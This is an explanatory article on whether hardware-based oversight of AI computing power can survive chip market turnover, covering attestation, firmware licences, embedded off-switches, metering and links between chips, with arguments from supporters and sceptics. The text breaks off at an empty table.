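# AI chip market turnover and whether hardware-based oversight of AI can last

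## AI chips, their makers and hardware-based oversight

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built to do the large matrix calculations that training and running AI models require. Hardware-based oversight of AI means using these chips, or equipment attached to them, to check who has AI computing power and what they do with it. It relies on what are usually called hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are features in or attached to AI hardware that check or enforce a rule about where or how the hardware is used.

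Interest in hardware-based oversight comes mostly from the weakness of the alternatives, since data and algorithms, unlike chips, can be copied at almost no cost. A rule about high-end data-centre AI chips would also affect little else. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) cites an estimate that these chips were less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023.

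Governments already base some AI rules on computing power. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations, and the United States restricts exports of powerful chips. But Ansari's computer engineering survey, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), found that the EU, the US and the UK all lacked an independent technical way to verify the training figures that companies report. Export rules have a similar gap. Once a chip has left the country, neither the exporter nor the US Commerce Department has a reliable way of knowing who holds it, according to *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

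Chips could help to fill both gaps. The trouble is that the chips keep changing, and so do the companies that design them.

### What an AI chip does

Running a neural network is mostly multiplication and addition. In a typical layer, every output is a weighted sum of the inputs, $y_j = \sum_i w_{ji} x_i$, so a layer with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs needs 100 million multiplications each time it runs. Few of these depend on each other's results, so a chip with thousands of small arithmetic units can do thousands of them at once, while an ordinary central processor (CPU) does a few at a time and repeatedly accesses memory.

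Google Cloud's *TPU architecture* describes two ways of building such a chip. A graphics processing unit, or GPU, usually has between 2,500 and 5,000 arithmetic units. It can run many kinds of program, but it has to fetch numbers from nearby storage and write results back at every calculation. Google's own Tensor Processing Unit, or TPU, is less flexible and could not run a word processor, for example. Its multipliers sit in a square grid, 128 by 128 or 256 by 256 depending on the version, and each is wired directly to the next. The chip loads the model's weights into the grid and streams the data through. Each unit multiplies, adds its product to a running total and passes the total on, so nothing goes back to memory until the sum is finished. A 128-by-128 grid does 16,384 of these steps in every clock cycle.

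GPUs and TPUs differ less in circuitry than they once did, since Nvidia, the leading GPU designer, has put dedicated matrix units into its GPUs since 2017. The commercial difference matters more for oversight. Nvidia sells GPUs to anyone who may lawfully buy them, whereas a TPU is a custom chip, meaning one that a cloud firm or AI company has designed mainly for its own data centres. An outsider checking on a GPU's owner can at least ask the designer, a separate company, to vouch for the hardware. If the chip is custom, the same firm may be its designer, owner and operator, and would then be vouching for its own hardware.

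### From the designer to the user

Nvidia, like most chip designers, does not manufacture its own chips. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) names the suppliers at each stage, so we can trace a GPU from design to data centre and consider who could add or check a control along the way.

Nvidia designs its chips and decides which security circuits they will have. It also writes the firmware, the low-level software that runs on the chip, and keeps the keys used to mark firmware as genuine. Firms later in the supply chain cannot add circuits to a finished design, but several of them could refuse to handle a chip that lacks the necessary ones.

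TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung of South Korea then print the design onto silicon wafers. They are foundries, which manufacture chips to other companies' designs. A foundry knows how many chips it has made and for whom, so it is the obvious place to start a register of chips. Ansari describes one that would give each advanced chip an identifier and track it from fabrication to destruction. A government could also forbid foundries to make advanced chips without a required feature. This would work as long as few foundries can make such chips.

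SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung supply the memory for AI chips. They can report or withhold sales, but they cannot see what the finished chips compute. The US has widened its export controls to cover chips that use advanced high-bandwidth memory.

A packaging plant joins processor and memory on one base, and contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai (better known as Foxconn), Wistron and Fabrinet assemble and test the result. Physical protection would be added at about this stage, such as an enclosure that shows signs of tampering or a guarantee processor, a separate secure processor beside the AI chip that observes or limits what the chip does. Devices also receive the digital certificates that identify them at the factory. For its network switch trays, Nvidia describes a root certificate that it manages itself, an intermediate authority at its headquarters, and further authorities for each manufacturing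 facility that certify the individual devices.

The server maker comes next, building complete machines and selling them, sometimes through distributors. It could attach monitoring equipment, and it knows the first buyer but may not know the second. In one smuggling case that CNAS recounts, 2,400 AI chips passed through a shell company in Malaysia on their way to China.

A cloud operator's billing systems already record which chips a customer used and for how many hours, along with power draw and network traffic. The operator can also check a customer's identity or close the account. Ansari considers this kind of record-keeping deployable now. But each provider records only what happens on its own cloud, so this method misses companies that own their machines and customers who spread their work over several clouds.

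The last party in line is the user, who rents time and sends in code and data. In today's commercial practice the user does the inspecting, but an oversight scheme would often inspect the user instead.

### How a chip proves what it is

A hospital may want to run patient records through a model on a rented GPU without letting the cloud operator read them. It then needs evidence that the GPU is a real Nvidia chip, running real Nvidia firmware, in a mode that blocks the operator's access to the data.

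The evidence relies on digital signatures. A signing key has a private half, which the holder keeps secret and uses to sign, and a public half, which lets anyone check a signature but not produce one. Nvidia has a signing key for its firmware. Every H100, the Nvidia GPU that went on sale in 2022, also has its own key, based on secrets that the manufacturer fuses into the silicon. The small part of the chip that holds these secrets and checks the firmware is called the root of trust.

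When the chip powers up, it first runs a short program fixed in the hardware. This program loads the firmware and checks Nvidia's signature on it. Firmware altered by even one bit fails the check. As each piece of firmware loads, the chip also computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the piece is changed. The chip stores these hashes in a record that later software can add to but not overwrite.

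The outside server then sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the fingerprints and the number with its own key and sends them back. Because the number is new each time, an old reply can't be recorded and reused. The server follows the certificates from the chip's key up to Nvidia's root, checks whether Nvidia has revoked the chip, and compares the fingerprints with reference values that Nvidia publishes for each release. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists what the resulting report contains, including the hardware model, a unique identifier, whether the checked start-up was switched on, and whether the firmware and driver versions match their references. An attestation is a signed statement like this one, from a chip about its identity or software, that an outsider can check.

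*NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) explains that Nvidia's confidential mode also needs a CPU with matching protection, such as Intel's TDX, which isolates the customer's virtual machine from the operator. The hospital therefore gets two reports, one on the virtual machine and one on the GPU. On Blackwell, the generation after the H100's, the GPU releases the session keys only after attestation has passed, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). Blackwell systems also encrypt the links between GPUs, so Ansari's April 2026 remark that the technology did not yet support work spread over several GPUs is out of date. However, proving something about a training run on thousands of chips is a bigger task than protecting the links between them.

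This arrangement depends on the chip's designer at nearly every step, which matters for oversight. When a customer asks Intel's verification service to check an Nvidia GPU, the service forwards the evidence to Nvidia's service and returns the result. The separate root-of-trust chips in Nvidia's systems also carry certificates that lead to Nvidia's root, and Nvidia does not support anyone else's root (Nvidia, 2026).

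The other feature is the attacker the chip must guard against. The hospital worries about a cloud operator that has a business to protect and, in most cases, no wish to attack its own machines. A regulator would worry about the chip's owner, who has physical access to the hardware and may have a government behind it, so the same circuits would have to withstand stronger attacks. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), an early and influential case for on-chip controls, acknowledges that designers do not usually build commercial versions of this technology to resist a well-resourced attacker with physical access.

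### Where chips are, what they compute, and whether they run

Attestation can support different kinds of oversight. Each proposal aims to locate chips, determine what they compute, or stop or limit them. Some are much closer to use than others.

Location verification is the most advanced form of hardware-based oversight. A server can time a chip's signed reply to calculate the maximum distance between them. Nvidia has developed software that estimates a chip's country in roughly this way, according to Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running*, which cites a Reuters report. Wccftech adds that customers choose whether to install it. The tool is therefore for owners who want to know where their own chips are, and no rule requires them to show anyone the result.

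Finding out what a chip computes is much harder. A modest version would count operations, so that a developer could prove that a training run stayed below a legal threshold. More ambitious versions would prove which data went into a model, or that a safety test took place. The H100 already has counters for operations and memory traffic, but they are meant for debugging, and the chip turns them off in confidential mode because they could leak information about the work. Ansari says on-chip metering still needs research and development. The guarantee processor is at a similar stage. Aarne and Petrie, who are among its main advocates, call it a proposed technology in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (2025).

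Most of the oversight methods that work today operate outside the chip. Ansari reports that software analysing signals such as power use and network traffic has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. That result came from cooperative data centres, and nobody has systematically tested how well the software performs when customers disguise their work.

Cloud firms routinely cut off access to their chips by suspending accounts. For chips no longer held by a cloud firm or seller, the main proposal is an operating licence. The chip would slow down or stop without this signed, time-limited permission. Some chip firms already sell products with features they can switch off remotely, but in late 2024 CNAS knew of no widely deployed technical way to prevent an unauthorised holder from using an exported AI chip.

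Attestation is the part in ordinary commercial use, because customers want it. Nvidia markets it as the gatekeeper for confidential computing, and Google uses a similar mechanism to verify remotely that chips in its data centres have not been compromised. The commercial incentive for metering looks weaker, though there may be some. O'Gara and colleagues note that some customers have bought gaming GPUs in bulk to train AI, in breach of Nvidia's terms, and that a designer might want a way to prevent this.

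Ansari's survey of 20 mechanisms suggests that the pattern is general. Most of the mechanisms Ansari rates as ready are administrative or outside the chip: billing records, power meters, inspections and export licences. The least mature are those an international treaty would most need, such as metering and off-switches inside the chip.

### What it would take for a control to last

If engineers build a good control into this year's best chips, whether it lasts will depend on whether it survives a new chip generation, a change of designer, and a change in where chips are made.

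New generations of AI chips reach the market in quick succession, but each takes a long time to develop. Amin Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure, introduced the company's eighth-generation TPUs in April 2026, one for training models and one for running them. In *Our eighth generation TPUs*, he says Google foresaw the demand behind the second chip several years earlier, because hardware takes much longer to develop than software. A new security circuit would also take a long time to develop, and chips already sold would lack it. Even a service built on existing circuits can work differently across generations. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, which lets owners monitor their GPUs, covers Hopper (the H100's generation), Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but its daily attestation checks work only on the newer two. Hopper chips can attest in other settings, so missing hardware alone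 does not explain the gap.

A change of designer disrupts oversight more, because keys, firmware and reference values all belong to one company. Being able to check every Nvidia GPU does not help a verifier check a TPU. The designer's role can also be split within one product line. Google long developed its TPUs with the chip firm Broadcom, but for the eighth generation it added a second partner, MediaTek, according to Tom's Hardware's *Inside Google's TPU V8 strategy, delivering two chips for two crucial tasks*. Somebody has to make sure that both partners' chips implement the same control in the same way.

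Where chips are made also affects whether hardware-based oversight can last. Nvidia's *Sustainability Report Fiscal Year 2025* (2025) sets out plans to produce AI systems in the United States with TSMC, Foxconn, Wistron and others. This move should leave a hardware control intact if the new plants install device identities as carefully as the old ones. But if production moved to a foundry outside the reach of the government that requires the control, that government could no longer enforce it.

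heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* reports that TSMC apparently makes the main dies of Google's new TPUs. TSMC also makes Nvidia's GPUs, so a buyer who switches from Nvidia to Google still gets chips from the same foundry. An attestation scheme run by Nvidia would not cover the new chips, because they don't carry Nvidia's keys, but a register kept at the foundry would still list them.

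Views on hardware-based oversight fall into four groups. CNAS and others argue for building controls into the leading designers' chips, because few companies design such chips and the chips already contain much of the necessary circuitry. Sceptics expect any such controls to cover a shrinking share of the world's computing power as new designers, new chip generations and Chinese suppliers account for more of it. A third group would rely on controls that do not depend on one chip design, such as timing checks and separate monitoring devices, so that a change of chip matters less. Opponents of mandates think the law should not require chip controls, because the controls would create security risks and drive customers to suppliers without them.

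## The case for building controls into the leading designers' chips

A control built into a chip stays with it even if the chip is smuggled and resold. Aarne, Fist and Withers argued for such controls in a January 2024 report for CNAS. Ten days later, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a US research institute, published *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024), a working paper on controls that could qualify chips for an exemption from US export rules. James Petrie has since developed the idea into two detailed designs, one in firmware and one in silicon.

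### Why a few designers might be enough

Coverage depends much more on each designer's share of computing power than on the number of designers. If three companies supplied 90% of the world's AI computing power, three engineering programmes would cover 90% of it, however many start-ups shared the rest. O'Gara and colleagues describe a concentrated supply chain in which Nvidia dominates design, TSMC dominates fabrication, and most of the important firms are in countries allied with the United States. CNAS concludes that only a few governments would have to coordinate, and suggests that the US talk especially to Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan.

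AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already sell chips with many of the necessary features. Apple uses them to keep unauthorised apps off the iPhone, and many multiplayer games rely on a security chip in the player's computer to prevent cheating. CNAS proposes adding a hardened security module to every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would let the chip run only if its firmware was genuine and up to date and, where the rules required an operating licence, the licence was current. The update requirement may matter as much as the licence, because if someone found a flaw in the control, owners would have to install the fix to keep their chips running.

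Nvidia would need a reason to build all this, and the one usually proposed is access to export markets. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, asked for hardware features that could limit the training of large AI models, and said it could exempt chips that had them. CNAS wants the government to go further and commit in advance to rewarding designers that build a specified set of features. The reward might be a promise not to extend controls to new countries, or easier licensing for lower-risk customers in China. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes a similar approach, with requirements phased in because some mechanisms can use functions already on the chips and others may need years of research. These incentives depend on how strict the export controls are, because a designer that can already sell freely gains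 nothing from an exemption.

### An operating licence in firmware

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes the simplest version, which might be ready within a year. The licence is a small file containing the identity of one chip, a serial number and the number of clock cycles the chip may run. Petrie's example allows $10^{15}$ cycles. A chip running at 1.7 billion cycles per second, a typical speed for a data-centre GPU, would use them up in just under seven days.

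The scheme works as follows:

1. The owner sends the identifiers of its chips to a regulator. If the regulator approves, it signs a licence for each chip with its private key and sends the licences back. The chips do not have to be online, and email would do.
2. At start-up the chip checks its firmware and then looks in its memory for a licence.
3. The chip accepts the licence only if it names that chip, its serial number is higher than any the chip has used before, the allowance makes sense, and the signature matches the regulator's public key. That key is part of the firmware, so the designer's own signature protects it from alteration.
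4. The chip permanently records the serial number and adds the allowance to its meter.
5. The meter counts down with every clock cycle. At zero the chip halts and looks for another licence.

A chip with no secure place to record serial numbers could instead generate a request containing random data at each start-up and wait for the regulator to sign it. Old licences would then be useless, but the owner would need a new signature from the regulator at every restart.

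Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and because the aim is to turn chips on or off, without judging what they do. A regulator can refuse the next licence, but the chip keeps running until the current one is used up. In its December 2024 working paper, CNAS says it does not advocate remote shutdown at will and that licensing should be predictable for the user. Who should sign the licences is less settled. Petrie would keep chip companies out of the decision because they have a conflict of interest, but would let them distribute licences from their existing servers. A scheme could also require signatures from, say, two-thirds of a group of regulators.

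The designer would only have to change the firmware if the chip already checks firmware signatures, blocks a return to older versions and has memory that the owner can't easily rewrite. Petrie infers from Nvidia's documentation that the H100 meets these conditions. It is less clear how much of that memory is free, but Petrie guesses tens or hundreds of bits. If each licence used up one bit, 100 bits would cover five years only if licences lasted 18 days on average. The chip also loses any unused allowance when it powers off, so each restart would use up another licence.

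This control has the best chance of reaching chips already sold. A government could order owners to install the update or make installation a condition of easy approval for future purchases, and a designer could tie it to the warranty. Attestation would show who had complied. But these pressures work on owners who expect to buy more chips or want support for the ones they have. A smuggler who already holds unrestricted chips has no reason to install the update. Retrofitting would therefore mostly protect against future theft and resale, because a chip updated by its lawful owner would stop working for a thief.

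Petrie roughly estimated that a proof of concept for the firmware would take three months and a sturdier version six. The firmware would probably be simpler than the limits Nvidia put on cryptocurrency mining in 2021, which had to distinguish mining from other work. Two years later, though, Ansari wrote that hardware-enforced licensing was plausible but still had no working prototype.

Parts of the scheme could outlast any one chip. Petrie would use the same licence format and approval process for a later, more secure hardware version, so a regulator would not have to start again when the chips changed. A second designer could also adopt the format, though it would have to build its own checks. CNAS wants the US standards agency, NIST, to harmonise security features across the industry, and suggests building on Caliptra, an open-source specification for hardware-level chip protection.

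RAND's version has the same basic parts: a licence, a meter and a way of throttling the chip. O'Gara and colleagues explain that the throttle could slow everything or only one function, such as memory transfers. As Ansari describes the scheme, a GPU whose licence has expired falls to 1% of its computing performance. At that speed, 10,000 unlicensed chips would do the work of 100 licensed ones, and a one-month training run would take more than eight years.

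Intel On Demand already did something similar. Customers with fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon server processors could buy a licence to activate a feature permanently or pay according to use. The locked features included secure enclaves and hardware for compression and encryption, according to HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model*. On Demand is good evidence that a designer can sell chips with circuits that stay off until they are licensed. It is weaker evidence for operating licences, because Intel locked only optional extras and an unlicensed Xeon was still useful, whereas a GPU running at 1% of its speed would not be.

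Intel also seems to have abandoned On Demand. Buyers objected to paying again for circuits that were already inside their processors. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* reports that the company archived the supporting code in November 2025 and removed most of the documents from its website. HotHardware notes that the newer Granite Rapids processors lack the feature. Ansari's claim in April 2026 that On Demand was commercially viable was therefore already out of date.

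Intel stayed in the market and kept its product line, but a later generation lacked the licensing feature. Without an export exemption or a legal requirement, a control on AI chips could also disappear in a routine redesign. An exemption might give Nvidia a stronger reason to keep such a feature than Intel had.

### Off-switches spread through the chip

A firmware licence relies on a few shared components, and one successful attack on them could unlock the chip. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes scattering thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, among the chip's ordinary logic. Each block checks licences independently and controls a small operation the chip needs. One block might perform additions, and another might send data packets left or right depending on the first bit of their address. A block with no licensed allowance stops performing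 its operation correctly, which makes the chip's results wrong.

Every block has an allowance of zero when the chip powers on. The block generates a random number, which a controller on the chip sends to the licence issuer, probably through the chip's owner. The issuer signs a licence valid only for that number. The block checks the signature against a public key fixed in its circuitry, raises its allowance, then subtracts one for each operation. Petrie made the blocks switch themselves off by default because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a shielded chip in an unknown place.

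The random numbers have 128 bits, so old licences are useless. If a million chips, each with 10,000 blocks, used two licences per block per day for five years, they would use about $3.65 \times 10^{13}$ of the $2^{128} \approx 3.4 \times 10^{38}$ possible numbers. The chance that a new number matched any of the old ones would be about $10^{-25}$.

The blocks would take up little of the chip. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs roughly 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, and the rest of the block adds little. Petrie allows 40,000 transistors per block. For 10,000 blocks on an H100, which has 80 billion transistors,

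$$\frac{10{,}000 \times 40{,}000}{80 \times 10^9} = \frac{4 \times 10^8}{8 \times 10^{10}} = 0.5\%.$$

This figure counts only transistors. It leaves out the wiring that carries numbers and licences to and from the blocks, and the work of fitting the blocks into a layout that engineers have tuned for speed. But even an overhead several times higher would be small compared with the usual gain from one chip generation to the next.

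Running the system could be harder than building the circuits. For a million chips with 10,000 blocks each, and two licences per block per day, the issuer would have to sign 20 billion licences a day, or about 230,000 a second, unless one signature could cover many blocks. If the service failed for longer than a licence lasted, lawful users' chips would stop. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, backup keys in several places, and emergency routes such as satellite links.

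Redundancy favours the defender. An attacker in computer security usually needs to succeed only once, but here the attacker would have to disable most of the blocks on a chip without damaging the logic next to them. Petrie would also mix several types of block, including some that use no cryptography, so that a flaw in one type would not unlock the whole chip. Ansari sees a weakness in this arrangement because the blocks are physically exposed across the chip, with no single protective boundary around them. A separate guarantee processor would be easier to enclose but would be a single point of failure.

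The designer has to put these security blocks into the silicon, so chips already sold could never receive them. Adding the blocks would be fairly routine, since modern chips contain many circuit blocks bought from other firms, but the designer or an auditor would also have to check that every path for data or calculation ran through several of them. Engineers have built compact signature checkers and random-number generators, but Ansari lists the complete off-switch among the mechanisms that still lack a working prototype.

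Petrie permanently builds the public key into the circuit to prevent errors or tampering when the chips are set up. But the chip then depends for its whole life on whoever holds the matching private key, even if its designer closes down or another regulator takes over. Splitting control of the private key between several independent parties would reduce this risk.

### Counting what a chip does

Counting clock cycles limits how long a chip runs but reveals little about the work it did. To measure that work, RAND proposes adapting the H100's existing performance counters. Ansari reports that these counters also track power use and the data passing over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs, and PCIe, which links a GPU to the rest of the server. A licence could cap any of these quantities.

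The counters are useful because different kinds of work produce different readings. O'Gara and colleagues, drawing on the RAND paper, associate heavy use of the arithmetic units with matrix multiplication, and NVLink traffic with training or running a model across several chips. PCIe traffic can come from saving copies of a model during training. A chip could sign its readings with its own key, as it does in attestation, and a regulator could add them up.

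Adding them up is harder than it sounds. An H100 can do about $10^{15}$ operations per second at 16-bit precision. If it averaged 40% of that, a training run at the EU's threshold of $10^{25}$ operations would take

$$\frac{10^{25}}{0.4 \times 10^{15}} = 2.5 \times 10^{10} \text{ chip-seconds},$$

or 10,000 chips for 29 days. The regulator would need readings from all 10,000, and some assurance that the developer had not left out another 10,000. O'Gara and colleagues therefore treat the layout of a cluster as something to verify in its own right.

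The designer would have to protect the counters from the chip's owner and find a safe way to leave them on in confidential mode. Since the counters exist, a firmware update could plausibly add basic metering to chips already sold. Ansari considers this the cheapest form of metering but the weakest against a hostile owner. It would suit domestic rules under which cloud firms cooperate. A version that could support a treaty would probably need new hardware, and nobody has demonstrated one.

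### Limiting the links between chips

Large training runs need thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. Limiting those exchanges would restrict the size of a run without anyone having to inspect the code, and would not affect smaller jobs. RAND's "fixed set" proposal would let a chosen group of chips communicate at full speed with each other but only slowly with anything outside the group. Ansari traces one suggested limit, less than 1 gigabyte per second outside the group, to a BIS request for comment.

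Limiting the connections between chips to 1 gigabyte per second would greatly slow training. A full set of updates for a model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, is 140 gigabytes. An H100's NVLink connections can carry up to 900 gigabytes per second, so in principle they could transfer the updates in about a sixth of a second. At 1 gigabyte per second, the transfer would take 140 seconds, and training repeats such exchanges many thousands of times.

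O'Gara and colleagues also describe an adjustable cap on the number of other chips each chip can connect to. Each chip would have a cryptographic identity and would check the identity of any other chip before exchanging data with it. Only a regulator or another trusted party could change the cap. This would be more practical than limiting each chip to a fixed set of others in a large data centre, where chips regularly fail and need replacing. CNAS also favours adjustable limits, because methods of training AI change faster than hardware.

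To enforce a cap, the designer would need to add the identity checks and preferably encrypt the links, so that chips without the right keys could not use each other's data. O'Gara and colleagues expected future GPUs to have the encryption hardware for commercial reasons, and Blackwell systems now do. The H100 has it only for PCIe. Older chips might be able to run occasional identity checks, but these would probably be less secure. It is also unclear which part of a cluster should enforce the limit, because a network switch can detect only the devices connected to it and data centres mix equipment from several suppliers. Ansari classifies chip-level restrictions as speculative and says no chip yet enforces them.

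A limit on links between chips could also become useless even if every chip still had it. Researchers are developing training methods that need much less communication, and Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Those models are small by frontier standards, but if the methods scale up, separate groups of chips could contribute to one large training run despite the limit. O'Gara and colleagues think licensing and location checks, which act on each chip individually, are less vulnerable to this change.

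### When the owner is the attacker

The main objection to all these controls is that the person they restrain holds the chip. Rohlf (2024), a security practitioner, compares them to digital rights management, the locks that publishers put on films and games. Rohlf grants that the iPhone's security hardware has largely held up in recent years. But getting round an export control would be worth far more to a government than unlocking a phone, so attackers would spend far more on it. Rohlf concludes that the implementation must be nearly perfect, and that the cost of defeating it should rise at least in proportion to the number of chips. If one weakness unlocked every chip, the scheme would be cheap to defeat.

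Repairs are another point of dispute. CNAS expects licences to force owners to install security updates, but Rohlf doubts that a designer could easily repair a control on machines that an adversary holds. Both could be right, because the threat of losing a licence would make owners install updates unless they had already defeated the licence check.

Supporters reply that tampering only has to be costly and detectable. CNAS distinguishes owners by how much they would spend on tampering and whether they fear discovery. Chips that showed permanent signs of interference could be enough to deter owners who fear discovery, whether they would spend little or a lot, provided that inspectors sometimes checked a sample. If an owner had tampered with 1% of a large stock, an inspector who examined 300 chips at random would have a $1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 95\%$ chance of picking at least one tampered chip.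 Ansari also prefers this standard to absolute tamper-proofing, and compares it with International Atomic Energy Agency inspections.

Petrie argues that physical attacks might need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. CNAS adds that a protective enclosure can deter tampering if opening it risks destroying the chip. Suppose a chip costs \$30,000, each attempt to unlock one costs another \$10,000, and half the attempts ruin the chip. A working unlocked chip then costs \$80,000 on average. That price would deter a company that could buy or rent licensed chips instead, though it might not deter a government with no other way to get the chips.

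The reply therefore holds best for countries that admit inspectors and want to keep buying chips, and it doesn't hold for what CNAS calls an openly adversarial owner, who will spend heavily and doesn't mind being caught. CNAS recommends introducing controls first where the risk is lower, with official attempts to break them and a public prize for finding weaknesses. It thinks leading firms could make their hardware adequately secure in 18 months to four years. In April 2026 Ansari still saw a substantial though narrowing gap between commercial attestation and attestation that could withstand a state with physical access to the chips.

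Better security would not meet Rohlf's other condition, that every chip powerful enough to fall under the export rules must have the control. Otherwise, an adversary will use chips without it. CNAS's plan could come close to meeting this condition for chips that depend on American and allied suppliers, since it covers all export-controlled data-centre AI chips. It would not cover chips that China designed and made for itself, and Rohlf noted in 2024 that China planned to start at least 18 semiconductor projects that year.

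## The case that the chip market will outrun built-in controls

Sceptics expect controls built into today's leading chips to become less effective as market turnover changes who designs the chips and what they do. New designers may sell chips without the controls, and buyers may move to chips built only to run models, which a rule about training could miss. Sceptics also expect developers to need less hardware for the same result and to spread training over distant sites. Both changes would weaken oversight even if Nvidia were the only supplier.

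The sceptics disagree with one another about AI policy in general. Lennart Heim, who wrote a 2024 essay on the limits of hardware-enabled mechanisms, favours governing AI through computing power. Ansari quotes Heim and colleagues calling that approach "particularly important". Milton Mueller of the Georgia Institute of Technology rejects the whole project. Mueller argues in *Rethinking AI Governance* (2024) that "AI" is only a loose label for many applications of computing, so governing it would mean controlling chips, cloud providers, data, networks and software all at once. Mueller's *It's just distributed computing* describes AI as a general function of a worldwide system of connected computers and traces primitive forms of it to the 1950s. Ansari considers Mueller's position the strongest sceptical one in the literature.

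Mueller's argument is hard to rebut if the aim is to govern every use of AI. A rule limited to the largest training runs would have to cover far fewer chips, because those runs use a kind that makes up a tiny share of production. For such a rule, the dispute is about how long the work governments want to oversee will keep needing large numbers of those chips.

### Every new designer starts again

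The firmware licence needs security features that the H100 appears to have, but somebody would have to check for them in Google's TPUs and in every start-up's chip. Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* acknowledges that the difficulty depends on details of each chip's architecture that designers do not publish. O'Gara and colleagues also say that mechanisms must adapt to varied chip designs and network layouts. Off-switches spread through the silicon would need even more work, because engineers would have to find suitable operations to control in each design. A TPU's grid of multipliers offers different choices from a GPU's thousands of separate arithmetic units.

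Each new designer also needs a reason to build in controls. CNAS proposes easier exports as the incentive, but a cloud firm that keeps its custom chips in its own domestic data centres gains nothing from an export exemption. A start-up might eventually benefit, but it has fewer engineers to spare and may not survive that long.

The engineering looks manageable. Petrie roughly estimated that a sturdy firmware version would take six months, and several designers could work at the same time from one licence format. If the law required a control, a new designer could plan for it from the start, as it already does for electrical safety rules. Turnover is therefore a bigger problem for voluntary schemes, in which a government has to persuade each company separately.

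A high market share for controlled chips might still not be enough. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that the number of untracked chips matters even if most chips are easy to track, and says a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train. Suppose the world had 10 million chips as powerful as the H100, and 98% of them carried a control. The remaining 2% would be 200,000 chips, enough for two training runs of 100,000 GPUs each.

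Those 200,000 chips would matter less if they were scattered among thousands of small owners. Ownership of custom chips is concentrated, because one company may own nearly all the chips of a given design. But such a company is large and easy to find, and a government with authority over it could inspect its data centres or demand its records without changing the chips.

### Chips built only to run models

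Training creates a model, and inference means running it. Barnett notes that a model trained on tens of thousands of GPUs can run on a cluster of only a few.

Some proposed controls apply only to training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of firmware that blocks any training spread across more than 16 GPUs. Such a rule would deliberately allow inference, but it might also exempt chips sold only for inference, such as the second of Google's eighth-generation TPUs. If owners could train on those chips, the gap in the rule would grow as more of them were sold.

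*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) leaves open what a treaty's chip controls would cover, partly because the answer depends on the state of technology at the time. The parties would have to agree on which chips are relevant to AI, whether to exempt consumer GPUs, and what counts as a data centre. They could require controls on every chip above some level of performance, or choose chips by their intended use or user. A performance test seems likely to remain effective for longer, since it would cover a fast inference chip regardless of how its maker labelled it.

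Whether oversight needs to cover inference chips depends on its purpose. The agreement Barnett describes bans training above a set amount of computation but lets people keep running existing models, on the assumption that these are not catastrophically dangerous. Enforcing that agreement would not require controls on an inference chip that could not train anything.

Reasoning models weaken that assumption because they give better answers when they run for longer. Part of their ability comes from computation after training, which a limit on training does not cover. Barnett replies that if dangerous levels of ability required a great deal of inference, only large clusters could supply it, and inspectors would already be monitoring those. The reply fails if someone trains a dangerous model that needs little hardware to run. Inspectors would then have to monitor small clusters as well, which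 Barnett thinks might be prohibitively difficult.

Monitoring workloads also has limits. Ansari reports that software can currently tell training from inference by their patterns of activity, but warns that these patterns may converge. Ansari also finds no comprehensive framework for governing inference. In 2024, Heim and colleagues judged that cloud firms could not verify a customer's work in detail without looking at the customer's code or data, though confidential computing was getting closer to making this possible.

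The shift to inference chips therefore weakens some controls much more than others. A limit on training, or on links between chips, may not cover inference chips at all. An operating licence that counts clock cycles would work the same way on an inference chip as on a GPU, if the designer included it.

### Less hardware for the same result

In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 CPU cores on a system that classified pictures of cats. A paper published a year later reported solving the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs. Hooker (2024) recounts this case in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, an essay about legal thresholds such as the EU's $10^{25}$ operations. A rule written in 2012 for clusters of thousands of CPUs would not have covered the second system.

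That saving came from a better-suited chip, but Hooker is more concerned with savings from better methods and data. Removing duplicates from the training text, for instance, can shorten training without making the model worse. Hooker also cites Aya 23 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), which easily outperforms the older BLOOM with 176 billion. Parameters are an imperfect measure of training cost, however. A common approximation for the operations needed is

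$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in the training text. A model with 8 billion parameters costs as much to train as one with 176 billion if it reads 22 times as much text. So the comparison shows that small models have improved greatly, but it doesn't show how much less hardware their developers needed.

Barnett cites more direct estimates, in which the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. If a training run takes 100,000 chips today, and the chips and the length of the run stay the same, the time until a smaller number would be enough is

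$$t = \frac{\ln(100{,}000/n)}{\ln g},$$

where $n$ is the smaller number of chips and $g$ is the yearly improvement.

| Chips needed | At 3 times a year | At 60 times a year |
|---|---|---|
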